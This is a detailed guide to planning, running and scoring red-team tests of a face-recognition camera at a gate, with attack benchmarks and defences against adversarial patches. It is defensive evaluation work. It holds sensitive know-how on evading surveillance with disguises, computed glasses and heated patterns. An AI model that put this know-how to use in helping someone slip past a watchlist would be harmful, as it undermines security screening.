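Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, think that even a test that attacks the whole system is too narrow. They trace red teaming to Prussian war games and describe it as an exercise in critical thinking that AI developers have reduced to finding flaws in finished models. They want red teams to question a system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the gate, such a team would ask whether the service needs face recognition at all, who removes outdated entries from the watchlist, and what the guards do when the software is down.

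Majumdar and colleagues mainly criticise tests of generative AI for being too narrow, but a test of a vision system can be just as narrow. The broad review they favour has no natural end, and a supplier can dismiss its findings as opinion. A recording of a volunteer on the watchlist walking past the camera unnoticed is much harder to dismiss. The planner can get much of the benefit of both the review and the test by holding a one-day discussion beforehand to decide which failures the team should try to cause. Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not deal with every risk its red team raises.

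### Which attackers to imitate

Testing the gate requires imitating at least three attackers: a listed person acting alone, a smuggling ring and a hostile state. A vision system that withstands the state may still fail against a weaker attacker, because plain goggles can succeed where a computed pattern fails.

The ring has trouble learning which disguises work. Sending an unlisted courier through in a disguise teaches it nothing, because the courier wouldn't trigger an alert even without the disguise. Only members on the watchlist can test a disguise, and the ring may lose one of them each time a disguise fails. The team members who play the ring should therefore get only a few attempts at the gate and learn only whether the guard stopped them.

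Published lists of attacks help prevent a team from testing only what its members already know. NIST AI 100-2 (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts them by the stage of the model's life cycle they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For each category, a planner can ask who could carry out that kind of attack at the gate. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of attackers' tactics and techniques. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes ATLAS as drawing on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. ATLAS is most useful for working out the steps before an attack, such as how somebody would obtain a copy of the model.

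Such lists are less helpful with physical attacks. The category "evasion" covers glasses with a computed pattern, an infrared lamp and a lowered head, which differ in the equipment they need and in how to defend against them. It also leaves out distance, camera angle, lighting and print quality, which often determine whether a physical attack works. An ordinary scarf doesn't fit the category well, since its wearer needs to know nothing about machine learning. The planner should add a list of physical attacks that records what the attacker wears or carries, the conditions in which the attack should work, and whether a guard would tolerate it.

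### How much access to give

Full access to the model lets the team find weaknesses quickly and simulates an attack by a state that has stolen or bought it. Limited access better shows what an outsider could do. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access that SABER plans to compare: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box, which apparently means no access at all.

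If the same people do both parts, they should attack as outsiders first and receive the model afterwards, because they can't forget what they have seen. If time is short, two people can start with the model while the others work without it, as long as the two groups don't share what they learn.

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, rates testers' need for different kinds of access. For attacks on the model, it rates the need for the trained model, training data and evaluation data as critical, and the need for the operational environment as low. These ratings are poor guidance for attacks that are worn or printed, though they may be right for attacks on image files. A planner who followed them could obtain the model's weights but never schedule a test where the system will be used.

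The Sandia researchers also want the final report to list whatever the team could not assess and the risk this leaves. If the supplier withholds its training data, for example, the team cannot look for poisoned pictures and has to rely on searching the model for triggers. According to MITRE, successful tests make a system "safer" only in the areas the team investigated.

### Who sits on the team

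SABER combines specialists in physical materials, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. They work on site and need Secret clearances for the exercises. Testing a gate camera takes a smaller group: someone who can compute attacks, someone who can make convincing disguises, a hacker, and a former guard who knows what visitors get away with.

At least one member of the red team should know little about AI, like the product designers who thought up the disguises for Petrelli and colleagues. Specialists might have started with computed patterns instead.

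In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence and security agencies, set up an AI red team in 2021. The team's founder describes its work in a talk summary on the conference site MLconf. The team examined a deepfake detector, the language model RoBERTa, and SkyScan, a tool that photographs aircraft and labels the pictures automatically. It judged each tool on ethics, bias and user experience as well as security.

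The founder warns against "Model Groupthink" and considers an adversarial mindset as important as technical skill. The team also found vulnerabilities where models connect to the software around them. These connections matter for surveillance because anyone who could corrupt SkyScan's labels, for example, could poison every detector trained on its pictures. Examining the user's experience is also worth copying, because a guard who doesn't know the camera struggles with lowered heads will not ask anyone to look up.

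MITRE recommends that independent parties test high-risk systems before a US government agency buys them. Outside testers need time to learn how the system works. The supplier's engineers can shorten this by answering questions, but they should not choose the attacks. The people who score the results should also be separate from the attackers. SABER does not fully separate these roles, because its government team both carries out attacks and measures their effects.

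### What is off limits

The test rules should define which attacks count and protect people and equipment. DARPA's programme solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), allows a team to hack into a vehicle and steal its model's weights. The team may not take over the steering directly, because that would reveal nothing about the AI. This rule suits a research programme, but a real attacker would also use routes that bypass the AI, so an agency that adopts the rule needs a separate security test for the attacks it excludes.

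At the gate, the team should enrol volunteers in a copy of the watchlist, not the real one. It should not experiment on visitors, use infrared light that could harm eyes, or enter the supplier's network without written consent. The guards should know that tests will happen during the month but not on which days, because they would look harder than usual on those days. A supervisor who knows the days needs a way to halt a test at once. The team should also lock away any pattern that works, since someone could use it as a disguise.

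### The result that would stop deployment

The service should write its stopping rule before the test, when nobody knows whom the results will please. It can derive the rule from the number of unnoticed entries it is willing to accept:

expected entries = *u* × *m*ᵤ + *d* × *m*_d

- *u* and *d* are the yearly numbers of attempts by listed people without and with a disguise.
- *m*ᵤ and *m*_d are the shares of those attempts that get past both the camera and the guard.

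Suppose the service expects ten attempts a year and would accept one undetected entry. If six people come undisguised and 3% of them get through, they account for 0.18 entries. That leaves 0.82 for the four in disguise, so the service could accept a miss rate of about 20% for disguised people (0.82 / 4). If all ten wore disguises, it could accept only 10%. A disguise that works is likely to spread, so 10% is the safer limit. For the same reason, the limit should apply to the most successful disguise, not to the average across disguises.

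The rule also has to cover unclear results. If the team makes too few walks to tell whether the miss rate is above 10%, the system should not pass. Otherwise, the easiest way to pass would be to test very little. The number of walks needed belongs in the measurement plan.

### A one-page plan for the gate

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Mission | Alert the guard when any of 500 listed people walks through |
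| Worst error | A listed person gets past both camera and guard |
| Under test | Camera, models, watchlist database, guard's screen and guard |
| Listed person acting alone | Cap, glasses, scarf or lowered head; no access; one attempt per disguise |
| Smuggling ring | Combinations of these, make-up, choice of hour; no access, but learns whom the guard stops; three rounds |
| Hostile state | Computed glasses and make-up, infrared light, trigger search, swapped photograph; full access to the model, but must break into the database; three rounds at the gate |
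| Comparison | Each volunteer also walks through undisguised, and in plain versions of any computed item |
| Team | Four attackers, plus a scorer who takes no part in the attacks |
| Off limits | Real watchlist, real visitors, unsafe light, supplier's network |
| Do not deploy if | Any disguise gets more than 10% of attempts through, the test cannot rule this out, or anyone passes without leaving a recording |
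| Not tested | Impersonation, since a match only brings an alert; supplier's training data |

The rule about recordings is there in case the camera saves video only when its detector finds somebody.

Somebody might dispute the decision to leave out impersonation, because an attacker could imitate a listed person to keep the guard busy while an accomplice walks in. The omission is written into the plan, so whoever approves the plan can object before the test.

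### SABER, GARD and the Armory tools

Agencies have good reason to run such tests. DARPA's *SABER* programme page states that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Most demonstrations of attacks took place in laboratories or under close control, often with full access to the model. DARPA also sees little capacity to assess systems already in service.

The solicitation treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can achieve in the field. This is plausible for a lone attacker with a printed patch, but less so for an opponent who first steals the model and then prints a patch for it, because that opponent has some of the advantages of a laboratory attacker. Bastian says that nobody has fully explored such combinations, so the risk they pose is unknown and may be large.

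SABER is meant to fill the gap with two nine-month exercises, each containing four experiments of about a week. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, which will probably carry optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder). In the other, it tries to make autonomous rotary-wing drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. The drones will probably have only optical and thermal cameras. The team has to consider several sensors at once. It gets general information about each system but no passwords or model weights in advance, and it has to obtain any further access itself.

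DARPA scores the team on the damage it does and on how little time and money it needs:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P × *P* + θ_T × *T* + θ_C × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, *T* and *C* are time and cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θ values are weights. If the three weights are equal, an attack that leaves a vehicle with 70% of its speed, with *T* and *C* at 0.1, scores 3.3. One that leaves it with 40%, with *T* and *C* at 0.6, scores 1.9. Favoring quick, cheap attacks makes sense if opponents prefer them too. At a gate where one miss could be disastrous, the planner should give *P* much more weight.

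The programme started later than planned. DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but HigherGov (2026) lists the defence company BAE Systems' contract as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. The contract is worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The contract site BidPulsar lists another, worth $4.7 million, for Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks and take part in field tests.

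If the original timetable runs from February, the ground-vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, followed by the drone exercise. No results appear to be public as of early December. Any results will apply only indirectly to a fixed camera or a satellite, though the drone exercise is closer to surveillance than the ground-vehicle one.

SABER's predecessor, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), aimed to develop a new generation of defences and a testbed to measure them (DARPA, 2021). Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, and GARD sought ones that would stop broad categories of attack. SABER leaves defence to others, though its red team will share feedback with the systems' owners.

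GARD also produced Armory, a virtual testbed for trying attacks and defences on models. According to Two Six Labs' *Open Source Strategy*, its developers adapted a copy in 2023 for JATIC, a Pentagon project that builds AI test software, and planned to replace the original with it that December. The result, *Armory Library*, is a free package for measuring how a model performs under attack. *Introduction to HEART* presents a related package for military test engineers. It groups attacks by whether they can be carried out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access. Such software could handle much of the computer stage of the gate test, but a person still has to print the glasses and wear them past the camera.

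### Planning errors and their signs

A common error is to test only the attacks on a software toolkit's menu, leaving out simple disguises such as a scarf or cap. Letting the supplier choose the test conditions is just as damaging. One sign of this is that every walk takes place at midday with volunteers looking into the lens. A planner should also ask whether the volunteers work for the supplier, because their faces may then have been in the training data.

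Another warning sign is a plan that uses vague words instead of a stopping rule. If the plan requires the system to be "robust" or its performance "acceptable", the people who want to deploy it can decide afterwards what the word means. Omitting the software's version number is also a weakness, because the supplier may update the software halfway through the test and leave the team with results for two different systems.

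Some plans are technically sound but cannot change anything. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a performance if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. If the plan names no official who can delay the opening, or schedules the test for the week before it, the service has probably already decided to deploy.

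## Running the test and measuring the results

The plan for the gate rules out deployment if any disguise gets past the camera in more than 10% of attempts. The red team should start with an undisguised baseline and cheap computer tests, and leave the expensive trials at the gate until last. Without the baseline, if somebody wearing the team's best pair of glasses got past the camera, nobody would know whether the glasses were responsible or whether the camera would have missed that person anyway.

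### Five stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | Ordinary misses and false alerts | Anything about attacks | At once, if the camera misses far more than the 3% the plan assumed |
| Digital attacks, full access | Which weaknesses the model has | Whether an attack survives printing and wearing | When new variants no longer do better |
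| Simulated scenes | Where an attack is likely to work | Exact rates, or the behaviour of cloth and guards | When the most dangerous distances and angles are clear |
| Physical trial | How often the camera misses people in real disguises | What the guard does | After the planned number of walks |
| Whole system with guards | How often people get in | Attacks that nobody tried | After the planned number of walks |

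Dela Cruz and colleagues describe a similar ladder, from digital tests on single frames to trials with visible and thermal cameras together. They find that most papers cover only the early stages. Their ladder has no stage for operators, but the gate needs one because a guard makes the final decision.

For the baseline, the team needs 99 walks without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the camera misses no more than 3% of undisguised people. The team should also run the recorded frames through the model alone. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* calls for checking that a model performs the same in isolation as in the full system. If it doesn't, something between the lens and the model, such as compression, may be changing the images, and the digital attacks would be aimed at the wrong input.

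In Petrelli and colleagues' first trial, the model VGG-Face identified every bare face at the gate but no more than 70% of them in the hall or the corridor, so almost any hat would have appeared to work in those two places.

If no attack works at the digital stage, even with full access, the model may be robust or the team's software may be faulty. The team can find out which by running the same attacks on an old public detector known to be vulnerable.

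### Simulated scenes and published benchmarks

The simplest simulation pastes a patch onto a photograph. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared this method with real photographs of seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a binder. For each object, they printed a patch designed to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label, and photographed it from many positions. They also built a 3D model of each scene from photographs, attached the patch to the object's surface in the model and rendered the same views. The table gives the attack success rate for each method.

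| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
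| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

In close-up pictures taken from the side, the pasted patch succeeded 60% of the time and the real one almost never did. Pasting can keep the pattern readable at angles where a real patch is barely visible. The 3D model avoids this error, and its overall success rate is within one percentage point of the real patch's. That agreement is partly luck, because the model's rates are 15 to 17 points too high beyond three metres and slightly too low in some closer views. If the gate camera is four metres from the path, it is in the range where the 3D model is least reliable.

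The real rates also don't fall smoothly. Between one and three metres, the patch worked better from the side than from the front, so a tester who measures only the front view could miss the worst case.

Lighting can matter even more than geometry. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the *REAP* benchmark from 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs. They worked out the tilt and lighting of each sign so software could add a patch with matching perspective, brightness and contrast. For comparison, they placed clean drawings of signs on random backgrounds, as many earlier studies had done. The table shows attack success rates on the drawings and on the real signs for attackers with full access to the detector.

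| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73% → 39% | 89% → 39% | 57% → 28% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88% → 56% | 91% → 53% | 73% → 38% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 100% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 96% → 84% |

The drawings overstate every attack and can mislead someone choosing a detector. With the smallest patch, YOLOF looks much weaker than Faster R-CNN on the drawings, but the two are equally vulnerable on real signs. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. However, REAP's patches are digital, and signs are flat and rigid, so its figures should not be applied to coats or faces.

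*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a driving simulator to compare 23 attacks and 48 detectors. Each attack on people or vehicles appeared in the same 7,200 views, covering ten kinds of weather, eight directions and five distances. Most attacks meant to hide people reduced the share of people detected by less than 20%, while the best vehicle attack reduced the share of vehicles detected by more than 70%. The attacks were also less effective than in their original papers, which the team attributes to newer detectors and harder viewing conditions. The benchmark is useful for comparing detectors, but simulated pedestrians are a poor basis for predicting results at a particular gate.

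### Setting up the physical trial

A physical trial should vary as many conditions as the real site does. Besides printing, light, distance and angle, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists people passing behind objects, systems with several cameras, and software that recognises people by their walk as well as their face.

For the gate, the team recruits 20 volunteers of varied height, build, age and skin tone. Build matters most for printed clothing, which stretches and folds differently on different bodies, and height changes the angle at which a fixed camera sees a person. Each volunteer walks past the camera three times in each outfit, once in low morning sun, once at midday and once under the lamps after dark. Volunteers look ahead on some walks and down or sideways on others. The camera records them from about eight metres away,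 where they first appear, until they pass at one metre. If the service has bought several cameras, the team repeats some walks with a second unit.

There are four basic outfits:

- no glasses
- plain frames
- the same frames in a random loud pattern
- the same frames in the computed pattern

A clothing test compares four outfits: ordinary clothes, and garments of the same cut in a plain colour, a random loud pattern and the computed pattern. If 20 people each do three walks in each outfit, that makes 240 walks, or eight hours at two minutes per walk. Testing everyone in every combination of outfit, light, head position and camera would take several times as long.

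The team should randomize the order of the outfits. Petrelli and colleagues' volunteers always made their undisguised walk first, so any change in the light or in how they walked could have affected the comparison. For each walk, the team should write down the time, light level, outfit, camera settings and software version.

People never walk the same way twice, which makes two similar patterns hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* avoided this problem by filming life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities with a screen attached. The screen could switch between patterns, a blank display and random noise while everything else stayed in place. The tests covered distances from two to nine metres and angles up to 45 degrees to either side. The patterns' effect generally weakened with distance, but with large, unexplained spikes.

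A screen gives off light and does not fold, so this method is better for comparing patterns than for estimating how often one will work on cloth. When real people held the patterns, the patterns failed to prevent detection in most of the positions tried. The team also ran physical tests on detectors other than the one used to compute the patterns, but left out the results because they were "not good enough to be reported". If other teams also leave out poor results, published papers will make transfer between detectors look easier than it is.

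### How many walks are enough

Suppose the camera raises no alert in 12 of the 60 walks with computed glasses. The rate is 20%, but another 60 walks would probably give a different count. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson formula is a good choice for small samples:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

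Here *p* is the observed rate (0.20), *n* is the number of walks (60) and *z* is 1.96. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 32%. Even the low end is above the plan's 10% limit, so the gate can pass only if guards stop many of these people without an alert. That is unlikely with 3,000 visitors a day.

If nobody evades the camera in 60 walks, the true evasion rate may still be about 5%. At that rate, the chance of 60 walks without an evasion is 0.95⁶⁰, or roughly one in 20. The next table shows how many walks the team needs to rule out a rate above 10% with 95% confidence.

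| Evasions | Walks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |

With 60 walks, the team can accept at most one evasion. If a disguise's true success rate is 5%, half the limit, the system would still fail about four out of five such trials. If the service expects rates near 5%, it should plan for about 180 walks per disguise, which would give such a system about an 80% chance of passing.

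The team may stop testing a disguise early once it can no longer pass, but not because the early results look good. If the team picked the disguise because it did well in a few practice walks, those walks must not count towards the 60, since part of that success may have been luck.

These calculations treat the walks as independent, but three walks by one person are not. Petrelli and colleagues found that the hardest white volunteer to identify was eight times harder than the easiest. A common correction is

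effective number of walks = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

where *m* is the number of walks per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's walks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, 60 walks by 20 people are worth only about 38 independent ones. The interval for 12 evasions widens to between 10% and 35%, and the upper limit for no evasions rises from 5% to nearly 8%. Sixty people walking once each would tell the team more than 20 people walking three times.

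Small groups have the same problem. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports success rates from 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. If 16 of the 20 trials succeed, the interval runs from 58% to 92%, so a ten-point difference between two combinations could easily be due to chance. Testers should still report results separately for each skin tone, with the counts, because a good average can hide a group for which the system performs badly.

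### What the control walks reveal

Suppose the four outfits give these results at the gate.

| Outfit | No alert | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glasses | 2 of 60 | 3% | 1–11% |
| Plain frames | 6 of 60 | 10% | 5–20% |
| Random loud pattern | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8–26% |
| Computed pattern | 12 of 60 | 20% | 12–32% |

Yuan and Zhang call the difference between the failure rates with and without a patch the "attack gain". The computed glasses have a gain of 17 points over bare faces, with an interval of roughly 6 to 28, so wearing them clearly helps. Their gain over the random pattern is only 5 points, with an interval from −9 to 19, so the trial gives no good evidence that the computation contributed anything. Determining whether a 5-point difference is real would take about 900 walks in each outfit, or fewer if every volunteer wore both. Separating the effect of the pattern from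 that of the frames takes much less effort on a computer.

The cause makes little difference to whether the gate passes the test, because the glasses get too many people through either way. But it affects the repair, since training the model to resist the computed pattern might not help it detect people in plain frames. The plain frames also exceed what the plan allows, because six evasions in 60 walks cannot rule out an evasion rate above 10%.

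A reader comparing two reports should check how each defines success. In REAP, Faster R-CNN missed 20% of signs without a patch and 51% with the smallest patch, an increase of about 30 points. The attack success rate in the same test was 39%, because Hingun and colleagues counted only signs that the detector had found without a patch. Both figures are correct, but a supplier would probably prefer to quote the lower one.

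### From single frames to alerts

Many papers report the share of video frames in which an attack works. That figure is a poor measure of whether the system will raise an alert, because alerts depend on how the software combines frames.

Suppose a person is in view for 25 frames and an attack cuts the detection rate to 20% per frame. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.8²⁵, or 99.6%, so a system that needs only one detection will almost certainly raise an alert. A system that requires 15 detections out of 25 will raise an alert about once in every 70,000 times a person passes through the view.

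But real frames are not independent. The table compares three cases, all with the same 20% detection rate per frame. In the middle column, the frames are grouped into five blocks of five, and the detector produces the same result for every frame in a block.

| Detections needed | Independent frames | Five blocks | All 25 frames alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 67% | 20% |
| 5 | 58% | 67% | 20% |
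| 10 | 1.7% | 26% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.001% | 6% | 20% |

The tester cannot calculate the alert rate from the frame score alone, so it is best to run the recorded walks through the system's real alert rule and count how many raise an alert. If the supplier changes the rule, the team can apply the new one to the same recordings. The comparison should include strangers as well as volunteers, because a rule that needs only one matching frame also gives each stranger 25 chances to cause a false alert.

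Petrelli and colleagues' majority rule can pick a person who has fewer than half the votes. If the software named one person in five frames, a second in four and a third in two, the rule would pick the first.

Treating frames as separate trials also makes results look too certain. Petrelli and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of recognition, and found a coefficient of 0.29 for men (interval 0.19 to 0.40), so men's odds of being recognised were about a third higher than women's. If they had counted each of the 429 recordings once, the interval would have extended at least about 0.38 on either side of the estimate, so they must have counted individual faces in the frames. With only 20 men and 19 women, a few people who were unusually easy or hard to recognise could easily account for the difference.

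### Keeping the right identity

A courtyard camera that follows visitors after they pass through the gate needs separate metrics for its tracker. The printed patches in *PapMOT* (2025), for example, disrupt how the tracker links detections between frames.

Researchers usually measure attacks on tracking by counting identity switches, the times a person's path gets a new number. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) notes that they use this count both for attacks that break a person's path and for attacks that swap two people's paths. The report should count swaps separately, because a swap can make an alert follow an innocent visitor and is harder for the operator to notice than a break.

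The number of switches also does not show how long the correct identity lasted. The identity F1 score (IDF1) does:

IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

To calculate IDF1, the tester pairs each real person with the path that fits them best. IDTP is the number of boxes with the right identity, IDFP is the number of boxes that do not fit the pairing, and IDFN is the number of times a person appears without the right identity. Suppose the tracker detects a woman perfectly for 100 frames but switches her ID number once. Her IDF1 is 50% if the switch comes after frame 50 and 95% if it comes after frame 95.

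An operator may care more about the longest unbroken path. For a loitering alert, the tester should report how often the system tracks a volunteer under one identity for long enough to trigger the alert.

### When two sensors disagree

If the system has both a visible and a thermal camera, the team should record which of them detects each person. The numbers below are an invented example with 100 walks in each outfit.

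| Outfit | Both | Visible only | Thermal only | Neither | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 92 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 93% |
| Printed pattern | 40 | 2 | 55 | 3 | 43% |
| Heated pattern | 30 | 15 | 10 | 45 | 75% |

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning sign. This works for the printed pattern, where agreement falls to 43%. The heated pattern is far more dangerous, but agreement is higher because the two cameras often miss the same person. A report should therefore give all four counts: people detected by both cameras, only the visible camera, only the thermal camera, and neither. If either camera can raise an alert, the number that matters is how many people neither camera detects. If both cameras must detect someone, even the printed pattern gets 60 of 100 people through.

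### Adding the guard

In the last stage, volunteers on the test watchlist walk in among ordinary visitors, and the team records whether the system raises an alert and whether the guard stops them. Suppose the system again raises no alert in 12 of 60 walks. In one of those 12, the guard stops the volunteer anyway because the glasses look odd. In the other 48, the system raises an alert, but the guard lets seven volunteers through after comparing the pictures.

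people who get in = (12 − 1) + 7 = 18 of 60

The miss rate for the whole system is 30% (interval about 20% to 43%), compared with 20% for the camera alone. A human reviewer can make a system better or worse. The two kinds of error need different fixes, because better software might help with the 11 people who caused no alert, but the other seven got in because of the guard's decision.

The team should spread the walks out, because if ten volunteers cause alerts in one morning, the guard learns that alerts are usually right. Three walks a day would take 20 working days, but even this schedule would probably overstate how well the guard will respond in normal use. The plan expects only ten real attempts a year. If one visitor in 1,000 causes a false alert, the guard will see about three false alerts a day, or roughly 1,000 a year. About one alert in 100 would then be real, and a guard who has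 dismissed 99 in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too. The team can partly allow for this by running some walks months after the system opens.

The team should also test several guards on different shifts. Sixty walks past one guard measure only that guard's judgement, and a colleague on the night shift may do much worse.

### Ways a test can flatter the system

Some of these errors are deliberate and others are honest mistakes. Most leave traces in the report or the raw records.

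| What happened | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The team left out walks in which the software found no face | The totals are smaller than the number of walks |
| Somebody lowered the match threshold for the disguise trial | False alerts are more common than in the baseline |
| The team enrolled volunteers with photographs taken that day | Undisguised scores are unusually high |
| The report averages in views where the attack could not work | There is one overall rate, with no breakdown by distance or angle |
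| The supplier chose the best settings after seeing the results | Settings differ from one disguise to the next |
| The team counted frames as separate trials | A few volunteers produce very narrow intervals |
| The team stopped once the results looked good | There are fewer walks than the plan required |
| The attack software did not work | The attack also fails on a detector known to be vulnerable |
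| The guards found out the test days | They stop more ordinary visitors on those days |

Test walks are easy to leave out by accident, because software that finds no face often writes nothing to its results file. Suppose the system finds no face in 20 of 60 walks and identifies the person correctly in 36 of the other 40. Accuracy calculated from the file would be 90%, but the system recognised the person in only 60% of all walks. The team can prevent this error by having someone at the gate log every walk by hand. An official who doubts a result can then count the walks for one disguise in the handwritten log and compare that total with the report's.

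## Repairing the weaknesses and testing the repairs

In the invented trial at the gate, the camera raised no alert on 12 of 60 walks in computed glasses and 6 of 60 in plain frames, so the service has a weakness to repair. An engineer can often remove a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but a flaw in a model usually comes from its training data and training method together. Removing it may require costly retraining, which can also make the model worse on ordinary images. Musser, Spring and colleagues therefore expect owners to reduce the risk more often than they remove the flaw (*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2023).

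### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, software attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for a training picture, *y* for the right answer and δ for the change the attacker may make. The inner maximum finds the attacker's most damaging change, and the outer minimum trains the model to withstand it. The model learns to resist the kinds of change allowed for δ, but may stay weak against others.

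*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined two kinds of change to the training pictures. Each object had a 50% chance of carrying a patch, of which the team kept only the half where changes hurt the model most, and faint noise covered the whole picture. The table shows the Faster R-CNN detector's average precision at detecting people. The team computed each attack against the defended model.

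| Training | No attack | 2019 patch | Clothes with a repeating texture | Camouflage-style clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point here and does not slow the detector down. Training on patches alone did not help, and the detector scored 35.4 against the 2019 patch and below 2 against the clothes. PBCAT's benefit also depends on the detector. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored only 16.8 against the repeating texture when trained with PBCAT.

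There is little physical evidence. Li and colleagues ran the detector on four videos from the designers of the two clothing attacks, and it found the wearers in most frames. But the clothes were made before PBCAT, so their designers could not have prepared for it.

### Finding and covering patches

A separate program can also search each image for suspicious areas, such as those with unusually dense detail, and paint over them before the detector processes the image. This suits an agency whose supplier will not retrain the model.

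*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such programs on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision on attacked people was 31. The best program, NutNet, raised it to 77, and its lowest score for any pairing of detector and attack was 56. Another, PAD, averaged 76 but needed about 30 seconds per image. NutNet took 71 milliseconds, which is still slightly too slow for a camera that records 15 frames a second.

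When the team filmed printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and covered them, which hides them from the detector just as an attacker would want. The programs also had trouble finding natural-looking patches. They raised scores against these by at most 13 points, compared with up to 43 for more conspicuous patches, although the natural-looking ones did less damage to begin with.

Training a patch finder on more varied patches can help a great deal. The score of one program, SAC, rose from 4 to 71 against a patch design that was not in its training set, though another program's score rose only from 18 to 22. Ordinary data augmentation and added noise are not enough to make patch finders robust, according to *The Unseen Adversaries*.

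A buyer should ask how well the detector works with the program switched on. NAPGuard located patches more accurately than any other program, but NutNet protected the detectors better.

### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the classifier's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one that works with any image classifier. The owner must first specify the largest patch the defence should withstand. For a 224×224-pixel image and a 32×32-pixel patch, which covers about 2% of the image, the default setting gives 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels wide. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers all of it.

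Suppose a picture shows a missile launcher with a patch that makes the classifier answer "lorry".

1. The software makes 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask, and classifies them. If all the labels agreed, it would return that label and stop. Here it gets 33 "lorry", two "bus" and one "launcher".
2. It takes each copy with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. The "launcher" copy keeps its label all 36 times, because its first mask already covers the patch. The software returns "launcher". It would reject a "bus" copy, because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the label to "launcher".
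3. If no minority label had passed, the software would have returned the majority label.

The guarantee holds for any picture whose clean version the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. In the first round, the mask that covers the patch produces the right label, so the copies cannot all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the copy whose mask covers the patch keeps that label under every second mask, so the software never falls back on a wrong majority label.

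On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 possible labels, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended classifier. It guaranteed the right answer on 62.1% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image. Each picture took about 0.67 seconds. Using fewer masks cut that to 0.08 seconds but lowered the share of pictures with a guarantee to 44%.

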